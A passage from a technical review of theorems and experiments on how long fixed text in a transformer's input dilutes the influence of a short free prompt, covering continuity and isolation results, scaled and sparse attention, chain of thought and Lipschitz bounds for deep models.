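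With 100,000 tokens and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the proof sets aside the first 500 positions. Five changed tokens then make up at most 1% of the tokens that any later position can attend to.

Each layer's output therefore meets the same kind of condition as its input, but with a larger tolerance, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Working backwards from the last layer gives a suitable $\delta$ for the whole model. In the example, keeping the damage to 1% after one layer requires $\delta$ to be 0.005%, and each further layer requires a smaller $\delta$.

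The proof tracks the last position separately because it isn't enough for most vectors to stay close if the last one doesn't. The two inputs must therefore end in the same token.

### Sequences that a model cannot both continue

Pasten and colleagues say that a model "eventually learns" an infinite sequence if, for every prefix beyond some length, it gives the correct next token a probability that exceeds every other token's by at least a constant amount. The term describes the finished model's predictions, not how it was trained.

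If a model has learned a sequence in this sense, their isolation theorem guarantees some $\delta > 0$ such that the model can't also learn any sequence that differs from the first in infinitely many places but in at most a fraction $\delta$ of all places.

Suppose the correct next token leads by 0.3 in probability on the first sequence, and choose $\delta$ so that no probability changes by more than 0.1. The same token still leads by at least 0.1 on the second sequence, so the model predicts it after both and is wrong about the second wherever their next tokens differ. The proof uses the positions where the sequences have the same current token but different next tokens. There are infinitely many of these, because the sequences agree at most positions but differ at infinitely many.

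The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ..., in which each gap has one more zero than the last, differs from the all-zero sequence only at its ones. It has 13 ones in its first 100 digits, 140 in its first 10,000 and 1,413 in its first million. The proportion of ones tends to zero, so the fraction of digits where the two sequences differ eventually falls below any $\delta > 0$. If a model has learned the all-zero sequence, then from some length on it must also predict 0 at the end of every gap, where the correct digit is 1. Such a model could still get over 99% of the digits right, because the ones are rare.

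For the same reason, a model in this class can learn at most one of these four sequences: the all-zero sequence and the sequences with ones exactly at the powers of two, the squares, and the primes. For any finite set of periodic sequences, some transformer learns them all, but no transformer learns every periodic sequence, because a sequence with a 1 at every $k$th place differs from all zeros in $1/k$ of its places, which is below $\delta$ once $k$ is large enough.

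The theorem allows a model to continue both sequences correctly if its lead shrinks toward zero as the text grows. The paper's title, *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, refers to this choice between uncertain predictions and sequences the model can't continue.

### From a learned sequence to an overwhelmed model

Suppose the fixed string is a long run of zeros and the query token is another zero, with up to $m$ free tokens between them. The free tokens make up less than $m/(n_{fix}+m)$ of the input. As $n_{fix}$ grows, this fraction eventually falls below the relevant $\delta$. If the model has learned the all-zero sequence, it then predicts 0 whatever the free tokens are, even if they spell out a request to write 1.

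Pasten and colleagues state that, for every learned sequence, the model "must be overwhelmed by any sufficiently long prefix". If the definition covers all free strings of up to $m$ tokens, this is true of the all-zero sequence but not in general. Their argument compares inputs of equal length and requires the query token to match the sequence at that point. A model that had learned the sequence with growing gaps would correctly predict 0 after some lengths and 1 after others, even with the same query token. The corollary holds for one free length at a time, provided the query token matches.

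The argument also works without a learned sequence if the model's lead stays above a constant as the fixed string grows, for one free string of each length, chosen as a reference. Both a run of zeros and a chat prompt that always ends with the same marker can meet this condition.

The theorem proves that a suitable $\delta$ exists but gives no value for it. The required fixed string could have a thousand tokens or be longer than any context window, so only experiments or more precise calculations can show whether the effect matters in practice.

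### Zeros, syntax errors and periodic patterns

In their first experiment, Pasten and colleagues asked 12 models to complete a sequence of 0s and 1s that began with 190 zeros. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three Gemma models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, two versions of Llama 3 8B, and Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-4. For each rate of change between 1% and 50%, the researchers made 100 variants by changing randomly chosen zeros to ones, but never the last digit. They counted how many variants stopped the model from predicting 0.

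With 1% of the digits changed, which is a single digit, no variant altered any model's prediction. At 5%, or nine digits, variants altered the predictions of only two models. The number of variants that altered a model's prediction stayed at about three or below up to 15%, then rose to several dozen for some models at higher rates.

These results agree with the theorem, but they fall well short of showing that the models were overwhelmed. The 100 variants contained only zeros and ones, and they are a tiny sample of the roughly 700 trillion ways to change nine of the 189 digits.

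Changes near the end of the sequence altered the prediction most often, and changes near the start almost never did. A free string sits near the end, just before the query token, so randomly scattered changes probably understate how much it can alter the prediction.

The second experiment used 100 Python functions, each in two versions, one correct and one with a syntax error, such as `for` in place of an equals sign. The prompt contained two solved examples, followed by the question of whether the function would compile. The table shows how often a model's answer changed between the two versions.

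| Length of function | Model | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 21% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 7% |
| | Phi-4 | 0% |
| Under 100 tokens | Three Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 mini models | 82–86% |
| | Phi-2 | 66% |
| | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | 14–15% |
| | Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 | 8–9% |
| | Three sizes of GPT-2 | 0–4% |
| | Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 0% |

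Pasten and colleagues read the low figures as signs of continuity at practical lengths. They may be, but a model that can't do the task and always answers "1" would also score 0%. The theorem applies equally to all these models, so it can't explain why one small model detected 86% of the errors and another detected none. Differences in training are a more likely cause.

In the third experiment, the prompt was a block of zeros ending in a 1, repeated several times, and the models had to continue the pattern for 505 tokens without a mistake. Llama 2 7B succeeded up to a certain block length and failed beyond it, typically by writing another 0 instead of the 1. With ten repetitions, most of the 17 models tested had such a limit. Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B showed none, though the blocks tested had at most about 40 digits.

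Isolation predicts this kind of failure. But the limit for Llama 2 7B rose when the prompt contained more repetitions, which don't change the proportion of ones, so at least part of the failure came from too few examples. The limit measured at ten repetitions therefore isn't necessarily the one in the theorem, which concerns arbitrarily long prompts.

### Positions without a bound

The theorem fails if position vectors can grow without limit, as in the hand-built four-layer parity model of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. Flipping one bit reverses that model's answer at any input length, even though one bit is a smaller fraction of a longer input. The theorem also doesn't cover layer normalisation with a stabilising constant of zero, as in Chiang and Cholak's parity model, because it isn't continuous.

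Some practical encodings are unbounded as well. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. If scores are otherwise equal and the penalty is 0.1 per token, the tokens more than 30 back together receive about 5% of the attention, however long the text is. In such a head, adding fixed text can't push the attention on a free string just before the query toward zero. Heads with smaller penalties attend further back and give the fixed text more weight.

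### Scores that grow with length

Another escape is to multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, as Chiang and Cholak did. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, turned this into a replacement for softmax, with a learned number $s$ for each head:

$$a_i = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the attention score of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. If one token scores $g$ higher than all the others, they have at most $n \cdot n^{-sg} = n^{1-sg}$ times its weight between them. This shrinks with length when $g$ is greater than $1/s$, so the leading token eventually takes all the attention. If all the scores lie within $1/s$ of each other, every weight goes to zero, as with softmax.

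Under softmax, for example, a token with a lead of 5 gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 0.015% among a million. With $s = 0.43$, the new formula gives it over 99.9% in both cases.

The logarithm came from an experiment in which Nakanishi trained a model with 162 million parameters and let it learn a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

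Nakanishi then trained models of the same size with each formula on sequences of 1,024 tokens and adjusted their rotary encoding for longer texts without further training. The model with scaled scores predicted text well up to about 10 times the training length. It could also find a seven-digit number hidden in a text of that length, while the softmax model failed beyond short texts. Part of the difference came from the rotary adjustment, which made the softmax model worse even at the original length. Switching to the new formula late in training or afterwards gave only part of the benefit.

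Pasten and colleagues also swapped this formula into eight trained models and repeated the test with zeros, and predictions changed far more often. However, with the default $s = 1$, the swap multiplies every score by more than 5 at 200 tokens. The models had never trained with such scores, so some of the changes may have occurred because the swap disrupted the models, not because it made them more sensitive to their input.

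Scaling the scores removes the guarantee that enough text will overwhelm the model, but it can still happen. If no free token can outscore the fixed ones by more than $1/s$, the free string's share of attention still goes to zero. If a fixed token leads by more than $1/s$, it takes almost all of the head's attention, so a designed string may need fewer tokens than without scaling.

In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) later studied how fast the multiplier should grow. They find that the critical rate in a simplified model is $\log n$. Slower growth makes all the tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, and faster growth makes each token attend only to itself. They use this result to justify the scaling in YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and in Alibaba's Qwen models.

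Other analyses give rates from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$, or multipliers from about 4 to 190 at a million tokens. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting how many tokens score within each distance of the top one. The more tokens score close to the top, the larger the multiplier has to be to separate them. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that the rate depends on the keys closest to the query, not on the context as a whole, so no single rate is right for every head.

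*Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) adjusts the mean and variance of the attention scores according to position, and reports that models could then handle texts at least 16 times as long as those in training. Selective Attention, as *TabICLv2* (2026) describes it, computes a multiplier from the query alone. The theorem still applies, because a continuous function of a bounded query is also bounded.

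Xiang expects length-scaled attention scores to preserve information about a prompt for longer. Xiang also tested a related remedy, adding a logarithmically growing bonus to an instruction's scores. Models followed the instruction more closely but also tended to repeat it. In longer conversations, a constant bonus of the same average size worked at least as well, so the gain came from the extra attention rather than its logarithmic growth.

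### Sparse attention

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest version, sparsemax, a token that scores at least 1 higher than all the others receives all the attention, no matter how many others there are. Changing one token can therefore greatly change the output at any input length, which the continuity theorem rules out for softmax.

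*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* uses a more flexible function called $\alpha$-entmax and lets each head adjust its sparsity to the length of the text. On a task of recalling paired items, its model reached 95.3% accuracy at 1,000 times the training length. A language model with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, retrieved information from texts of 16,000 tokens with 97.4% accuracy.

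Like scaled scores, sparse attention helps a free string only if that string scores highly. If all the scores are equal, sparse attention spreads evenly and the longer string gets more of the weight. If the fixed tokens score high enough, the free string gets no weight, as in Hahn's proof for hard attention.

### Chain of thought

A model can also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Pasten and colleagues note that their theorem still applies when the number of steps is fixed, because extra layers could do the same work. This reasoning no longer applies if the number of steps grows with the input.

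Under greedy decoding, however, the theorem still limits what a chain of thought can do. If two long prompts differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, and the model's first token leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the model writes the same token after both. The extended texts again end in the same token and differ in an even smaller fraction, so the theorem applies to the next step with the same $\delta$. The two runs can therefore diverge only at a step where the lead is $2\varepsilon$ or less, no matter how many steps there are. For a small free string to matter, the chain of thought must include such a near-tie or rely on one of the other escapes. Under sampling, small differences in probability could also add up over many steps.

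In theory, chains of unlimited length make transformers very powerful. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a result by Merrill and Sabharwal for models whose numerical precision grows slowly with length. If the number of steps is polynomial in the input's length, such models can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with unlimited steps can carry out any computation. Earlier proofs relied on hard attention to find the right place on a simulated tape. The new proof uses attention to count, and simulates a machine that stores its data in counters. With causal masking alone, this fails on some simple tasks, such as recognising palindromes, so the general result also needs information about relative positions.

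Their model lies outside Pasten and colleagues' class for two reasons. It multiplies the scores by $\log n$, which it needs to pick out single tokens in arbitrarily long inputs, and its feed-forward networks include units whose output jumps from 0 to 1. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) instead makes the gaps between scores so large that rounding, which isn't continuous either, reduces every weight but one to zero. Neither result settles what a softmax model with bounded positions, unscaled scores and exact arithmetic can do with unlimited steps, a question that Pasten and colleagues left open.

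Pasten and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, trained to reason in long chains of thought, on the longer Python functions. o3-mini changed its answer between the correct and faulty versions in 79 of 99 cases (80%) and o4-mini in 74 of 99 (75%), compared with at most 21% for the models that answered directly. They attribute the remaining failures to continuity, but they didn't test whether failures became more common as the functions grew longer. That test would have helped to distinguish the effect of continuity from ordinary mistakes.

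## How long the overwhelming text must be

The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues guarantees that enough fixed text overwhelms a model, but it doesn't give a length. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how fast the free string loses its effect as the fixed text grows. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a long fixed prompt before a short free question, the same order as in the earlier sections. Xiang considers a short free prompt before a long fixed text, as when an instruction opens a long conversation. In both orders, the free string's effect falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the fixed text. But for trained models, the constants multiplying this rate are so large that the theorems guarantee nothing at practical lengths.

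### A long prompt before a short question

Yu and colleagues compare a model's outputs after two questions that follow the same prompt and have the same length and last token. The prompt is the fixed string, and the question without its last token is the free string. Their model is a decoder with any number of layers, relative position encoding (which includes rotary encoding) and no layer normalisation. Each such model has a constant $C$ for which

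$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \le C\,\frac{n_{question} + i}{n_{prompt}},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the logits after the two questions, each followed by the same first $i$ tokens of an answer.

The proof goes layer by layer. Causal masking makes the prompt's vectors identical in both cases, so only the $n_{question} + i$ tokens after the prompt can have different vectors. Since the attention scores are bounded, these tokens together receive a share of order $(n_{question}+i)/n_{prompt}$ of the last token's attention, however much their vectors differ. The first layer therefore changes the last token's vector by that order. This slightly changes its scores for the prompt tokens in the second layer, which changes the output by the same order. Each layer increases the constant but not the rate.

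The answer tokens count because their vectors can carry information about the question, even though the tokens themselves are the same in both cases. This is an example of relay, in which one token's influence passes through the representations of later tokens.

For the first answer token, the margin criterion holds once $n_{prompt} > 2C\,n_{question}/\mu$. Doubling the length of the free string therefore at most doubles the fixed text required, as long as the margin $\mu$ doesn't shrink as the prompt grows.

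Theorem 5.7 in the paper extends this to whole answers under sampling. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model produces a given answer. For any model and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there are numbers $c > 0$ and $d > 1$ with the following property. If the answer is longer than the question and the prompt is longer than $c$ times the answer's length to the power $d$, then switching to another question of the same length and last token raises the loss on that answer by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an answer that has a 90% chance after one question has at least an 81% chance after any other such question. Yu and colleagues call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon".

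A whole answer needs a much longer prompt than a single token does, because the small changes at each step add up. The total grows with the square of the answer's length, so $d = 2$ is enough if $c$ is large. Suppose $C = 1$ and the question has 20 tokens. A 400-token prompt then keeps the change in the first token's log-probability to 0.1, but keeping the total change for a 100-token answer to 0.1 takes a prompt of about 141,000 tokens. If the question and answer are both twice as long, it takes about 563,000.

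A value of 1 for $C$ is very optimistic. The constant contains the exponential of the largest possible attention score, and without layer normalisation that score can grow with every layer. If each layer can double the length of the longest vector, ten layers raise the limit on the scores, before exponentiation, by a factor of about a million.

### One prompt for many questions

A single very long prompt therefore can't get a model to answer many different questions correctly. Suppose that $N$ questions have the same length and last token but $N$ different answers, each longer than its question. Yu and colleagues prove that with a long enough prompt, the average loss is at least $\ln N - \varepsilon$. This is because the model assigns nearly the same probabilities to the $N$ answers after every question, and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The average loss is lowest when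 each answer gets a probability of $1/N$. For 90 questions, the best average loss is about 4.5, no better than picking one of the 90 answers at random. The bound holds even if the prompt contains all the answers.

If the questions differ in length, the bound applies separately to each group of equal length. With 45 questions of one length and 45 of another, the bound falls to $\ln 45$, or 3.8. If all the lengths are different, it gives no useful limit. With relative position encoding, a longer question moves every prompt token further from the last token, and this shift alone could change the answer.

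The result also fails for prompts whose length is only proportional to the answer's. Yu and colleagues show this with a one-layer model that spreads its attention evenly, which lets it measure the proportion of a certain token in its input. They use a question of $2L$ tokens, a prompt of $3L$ and an answer of $3L$. After one question, the proportion is never above 60%, and after the other it is never below 62.5%. This gap is the same for every $L$, and a feed-forward network can turn it into different outputs, each with high confidence. The example is consistent with the continuity theorem, because the question always makes up at least a quarter of the input. It shows only that some model can still respond to the question, and Yu and colleagues note that other models can't.

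### A test on competition problems

In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was an instruction to write a strict step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt was a hint, condensed from the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt combined all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt, with the number solved within ten attempts in brackets.

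| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (13) | 19 (21) | 30 (45) | 59 (76) |
| Short | 12 (13) | 19 (21) | 30 (45) | 59 (76) |
| Proportional | 42 (49) | 72 (73) | 75 (80) | 84 (88) |
| Long | 30 (34) | 61 (63) | 59 (62) | 77 (80) |

The long prompt did worse than the proportional one, as the theory suggests, but far better than no prompt. The questions therefore still affected the models' output, and the models were far from overwhelmed. This is unsurprising, since the 90 hints, each a tenth as long as a solution, were together only about nine times as long as one solution.

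When a model solved a problem given only that problem's hint but failed with the long prompt, it had often followed a hint meant for another problem. It could have confused similar passages, which would not require its attention to be diluted. Padding each hint with irrelevant text to the length of the long prompt would have distinguished between these explanations. The gain over the short prompt is also weak evidence about the effect of length, because only the longer prompts contained parts of the solution.

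### A short prompt before a long text

Xiang compares a model's internal vectors after two different prompts of at most $P$ tokens, each followed by the same text. The short prompt is now the free string, and the long text after it is the fixed string. Xiang calls the main result a "conditional no-hair theorem", after the theorem that black holes keep almost no trace of the matter that formed them. Xiang's theorem covers softmax decoders with any number of layers $L$, rotary or no positional encoding, and layer normalisation before the attention and feed-forward parts.

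The proof begins with a dilution lemma. If no attention score is larger in size than $B$, the share of attention that the prompt receives from the $i$th token after it is at most

$$\frac{P e^{2B}}{P+i}.$$

This is a slightly looser form of the earlier limit on the free string's share, with $2B$ as the largest possible score advantage. The model's weight matrices determine $B$.

The next step tracks how the prompt's influence passes through one layer. Let $\delta_l(i)$ be the distance between the two runs' vectors at the $i$th token of the text after layer $l$. Then

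$$\delta_l(i) \le \frac{K_3 P}{i} + K_2\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(i),$$

where $\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i)$ is the average distance over the first $i$ tokens of the text after the previous layer, and $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ depend only on the model. The term with $K_3$ is the direct effect of reading the prompt. The average represents relay, in which the token reads other tokens of the text that have already absorbed information about the prompt. The last term is the difference that the token's own vector already had.

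Before the first layer, the text's vectors are the same in both runs, so after it the difference is at most $K_3P/i$. In the second layer, relay averages these differences over all the tokens up to $i$. The early tokens, which come soon after the prompt, raise this average considerably. The average of $1/j$ over the first 1,000 tokens is about 0.0075, whereas the value at the 1,000th token is 0.001. In general, the average is about $(\ln i)/i$, so the second layer adds a factor of $\ln i$, and each later layer adds another. After $t$ tokens of text, the final difference is at most

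$$\delta_L(t) \;\le\; C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

Powers of a logarithm grow more slowly than $t$, so the limit eventually falls to zero. Yu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for this order, with $t^u$ in the denominator for any $u$ below 1.

The theorem holds for every text that could follow the prompt. Even a text designed to keep referring back to the prompt can't preserve the prompt's effect forever, provided the text is the same in both runs. If the model's margin stays above a constant as the text grows, the text eventually overwhelms the model in the sense used here, with the free string at the start.

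The theorem's one condition is that the vectors entering each normalisation step mustn't come too close to zero, because normalisation magnifies small differences between very short vectors. Xiang checked this on ordinary text of 1,024 tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the shortest vector at one point in the first layer allowed differences to grow by a factor of up to 167. A deliberately designed text might allow more growth. But real implementations add a small stabilising constant that Xiang's formula omits, and at its common value it limits this growth to a factor of 316. With that constant, the theorem would hold without the condition, though possibly with a larger $C_L$.

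### Why the order of the text matters

Yu and colleagues' limit for long prompts has no logarithms because the free string (the question) comes after the fixed text, so only the few tokens after the long prompt can relay information about the question. When the free string comes first, every token of the long text can relay information about it.

Xiang solves a simplified model exactly to show that the logarithms are unavoidable. In this model, attention is uniform and each layer multiplies what it reads by a constant gain. With a gain of 1, a 50-token prompt and 950 tokens of text, the difference after two layers is 0.25, compared with 0.10 without relay. With 99,950 tokens of text, it is 0.0048, compared with 0.0010 without relay. The difference shrinks as the text gets longer, but relay accounts for a growing share of it.

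### The length required for a 50-token prompt

The dilution lemma still holds if the score spread replaces $2B$. Xiang measured this spread in Pythia-160m, an open model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. The table shows how much text is enough to limit a 50-token prompt's share of attention to 50% and to 1% in a head with a given spread.

| Model and layers | Score spread | Text needed for 50% | Text needed for 1% |
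|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, typical | 2 | 370 tokens | 37,000 tokens |
| Untrained, largest measured | 4.3 | 3,700 tokens | 365,000 tokens |
| Trained, layers 1 to 3, typical | 17 to 18 | 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens | 120 to 325 billion tokens |
| Trained, deep layers | at least 69 | at least $4.6 \times 10^{31}$ tokens | at least $4.6 \times 10^{33}$ tokens |

Pythia's context window is 2,048 tokens. Before training, the lemma can limit the prompt's share within that window. After training, this would take more than a billion tokens even in the early layers. For the deep layers, Xiang could give only a minimum spread because the smallest attention weights were too small for 32-bit arithmetic.

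These lengths are only a first requirement for the theorem, since they limit the share in a single head. Each layer also multiplies the constant $C_L$ by $e$ raised to the score spread, so twelve layers with a spread of 17 would multiply it by about $10^{88}$. Even if $C_L$ were 1, the logarithms would make the limit useless in practice, because a 12-layer model with a 50-token prompt would need about $2 \times 10^{21}$ tokens of text before the limit on the difference fell to 1.

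The calculation assumes that every prompt token gets the highest score and every later token the lowest. This is far from what happens, so the result doesn't show that the prompt keeps its influence for so long in practice. In the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that the prompt's share of attention fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length. By 2,048 tokens, prompts of about 30 tokens received around half a percent of the attention, less than they would have received if all the scores had been equal.

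### How fast models lose the prompt

Xiang measured the loss directly by adding the same Wikipedia passages after both prompts in each of 400 pairs. The two prompts in a pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or in their entire content. The difference between the model's vectors fell approximately as $t^{-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means faster loss. The last column of the table shows what the final exponent would mean for ten times as much text.

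| Model | $\alpha$ in the first layer | $\alpha$ in the last layer measured | Ten times the text divides the difference by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
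| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.5 |

Training made the models forget faster even though it made the theorem's limit millions of times looser. Xiang traces the change to relay. In the last measured layer of untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 97% of the difference that remained at the end of the text and hardly decayed. After training, it accounted for about half. The change appeared early in training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens and before attention sinks.

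The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word. The size of the original difference therefore sets the starting point but has little effect on how fast it fades.

These exponents don't contradict the theorem's rate of nearly $1/t$, which applies only at far greater lengths. They are uncertain beyond the measured range of 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting slowed near the end of that range, and the first-layer exponent dropped to 0.24 over the last doubling of text length. Xiang attributes this to attention that rises and falls with distance, probably because of rotary encoding.

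The exponents are slightly too favourable for a guarantee, because they describe the part of the difference that is common to all the passages, while overwhelming depends on the full difference for one particular text. Measured without averaging over the passages, the exponents in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m were between 0.52 and 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67.

The same fading appears in text that models generate. Yang and colleagues checked the sentiment of each half of their prefix-steered texts separately. In texts of 256 tokens, 94% of first halves and 92% of second halves had the intended sentiment. In texts of 512 tokens, the figures were 92% and 75%.

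In ordinary generation, however, a prompt also affects later text through the words the model has already written. Xiang let models write freely and found that after 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still tell the prompt's language from the recent text, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia. The classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. A model that starts in French tends to continue in French because its own French text is part of its input. The theorem excludes this effect because it assumes the text is the same in both runs.

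### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang added a logarithmically growing bonus to the prompt's attention scores and measured the exponents again. In trained Pythia-160m, the last-layer exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. When Xiang fitted the strength of the bonus to each head, the exponent fell to about zero, so the prompt's effect no longer faded. In the untrained model, the simple bonus alone reduced the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06.

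Because the bonus disrupts the model, Xiang ran a control that applied the same bonus to an equally long passage at the start of the later text. This lowered the exponent only to 0.53. The prompt bonus raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 16%, and the control raised it by 10%. A prompt bonus of half the strength lowered the exponent to 0.48 and raised perplexity by only 2.6%. The effect on forgetting therefore came mainly from attention to the prompt, not from general damage to the model. The bonuses fitted to each head raised perplexity by at least 140%, so their result describes a model working far outside its normal conditions.

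The bonus was small compared with the score spread. For a prompt of 28 tokens and a text of 1,024, it is about 3.6, so a change of 3.6 in the scores was enough to undo most of the effect of a thousand tokens of text. Someone designing the fixed text can also benefit from this, since raising its scores by 3.6 has the same effect as making it 37 times longer.

### Any text and the best text

Both theorems give lengths at which any fixed text is enough, including text that attracts hardly any attention. A designer can choose text with high scores and may need far less. The limit on the free string's share makes the gap explicit. To keep that share at or below $\varphi$, it is enough that

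$$n_{fix} \;\ge\; n_{free}\, e^{D}\,\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi},$$

where $D$ is the most by which any free token can outscore the lowest-scoring fixed token. For 50 free tokens and a share of 1%, this is $4{,}950\,e^{D}$ tokens. If nothing is known about the fixed text, $D$ is the whole score spread, and a spread of 17 gives 120 billion tokens. If the fixed tokens score as high as the best free token, $D$ is zero and 4,950 tokens are enough. The gap is a factor of $e^{17}$, or about 24 million.

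Lower values of $D$ would reduce the length further, and with an advantage of 8.6, a single fixed token would be enough. But the free string can contain any tokens, including copies of the one the designer chose. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so the designer can get $D$ below zero there only by exploiting position.

Position can matter a lot, as attention sinks show, and repeating the first token in a free string later in the text can't reproduce its advantage. In deeper layers, the fixed tokens' vectors also depend on the text before them, which gives the designer more ways to raise their scores. Restricting the set of free strings also helps, because this may exclude the highest-scoring tokens.

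A designed text also has to work in every head that matters for the prediction, and different heads may give their highest scores to different tokens. If eight heads in the first layer each score a different token highest, a string with equal numbers of all eight tokens needs to be at most eight times as long, or about 40,000 tokens in the example. This is still about 3 million times shorter than the length guaranteed to work for arbitrary text. Limiting the share in each head is only part of a proof, since how far the logits move also depends on the value vectors and the later layers.

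The proofs that Stambler and colleagues computed for reordered text support the same conclusion, since about 480 fixed tokens were enough. The researchers didn't choose their fixed strings for high attention scores, so shorter strings might also have worked.

Finding the shortest string may be difficult in general. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of limited length makes a model give a required answer is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their result concerns the hardest cases and the best possible prompt, so an ordinary search could still find a string far shorter than the theorems require.

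## Why proofs for deep models are hard

Algorithm 1 gives usable limits for one layer. The theorems of Yu and colleagues and of Xiang cover any number of layers, but only at impractical input lengths. Neither approach handles a trained model with many layers and an input of ordinary size.

The one-layer calculation can be repeated for each layer, but the composition rule multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so the combined bound can become too large to be useful. If each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 10, the bound for twelve layers is $10^{12}$. A difference of one millionth at the start could then grow to a million, far more than any realistic margin. The bound can be large even when the constants are small. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the residual stream, so a part with a constant of 1 can still double a distance. Twelve layers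 contain 24 such parts, for a factor of up to $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

The true factor may be far smaller, because one layer rarely produces the differences that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector's first coordinate by 10 and divides its second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Multiplying the constants of six such pairs gives $10^{12}$, although the true factor is 1.

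Depth also makes the free string harder to describe. In the first layer, a free position can hold only one of 50,000 vectors, so Algorithm 1 can try them all. After that layer, the vector at a free position also depends on the free tokens before it, so the vector at the 30th free position can take up to $10^{141}$ values. A proof has to replace these values with a simple region that contains them all, which inevitably includes vectors that no text produces.

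### How far attention can stretch a difference

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. Take three tokens represented by the numbers 0, 100 and −100, and let the score be the product of two tokens' numbers. The token at 0 gives every token a score of 0, so its output is their average, which is 0. Moving it to 0.001 changes its scores for the other two to 0.1 and −0.1, and its output becomes about 6.7. The output has moved more than 6,000 times as far as the input, and replacing 100 and −100 with larger numbers would increase that factor.

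Layer normalisation rules this out by limiting the length of the vectors. For vectors no longer than $R$, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant is finite and grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ with the number of tokens $n$, with or without a causal mask. They also show that some inputs reach this rate at all practical lengths. In these inputs, all the vectors but one are identical, and they point either in the same direction as the remaining vector at half its length or in the opposite direction at the same length. Such inputs produced the predicted growth in experiments on BERT and GPT-2, but they were built directly as vectors, so real text may not produce them.

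On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the constant grew more slowly, roughly like $n^{1/4}$. In trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer inputs also had token vectors with larger norms.

The growth with length comes partly from how Castin and colleagues measure distance. They combine the movements of all the tokens' vectors, so if all $n$ tokens attend to one token and it moves, $n$ outputs move by the same amount and the total distance is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. A next-token prediction depends only on the final vector. If we measure distance by the largest movement of any single vector, one head's constant is at most

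$$\lVert V \rVert\,(1 + 2R^2 \lVert A \rVert)$$

at any length, where $\lVert V \rVert$ and $\lVert A \rVert$ are the largest factors by which the value matrix and the combined query-key matrix stretch a vector. This limit is still large. Measurements by Castin and colleagues imply that $R^2 \lVert A \rVert$ is at least about 100 in GPT-2 and BERT. With $\lVert V \rVert = 1$, the limit for one head is then about 200, and twelve layers with that factor give about $4 \times 10^{27}$.

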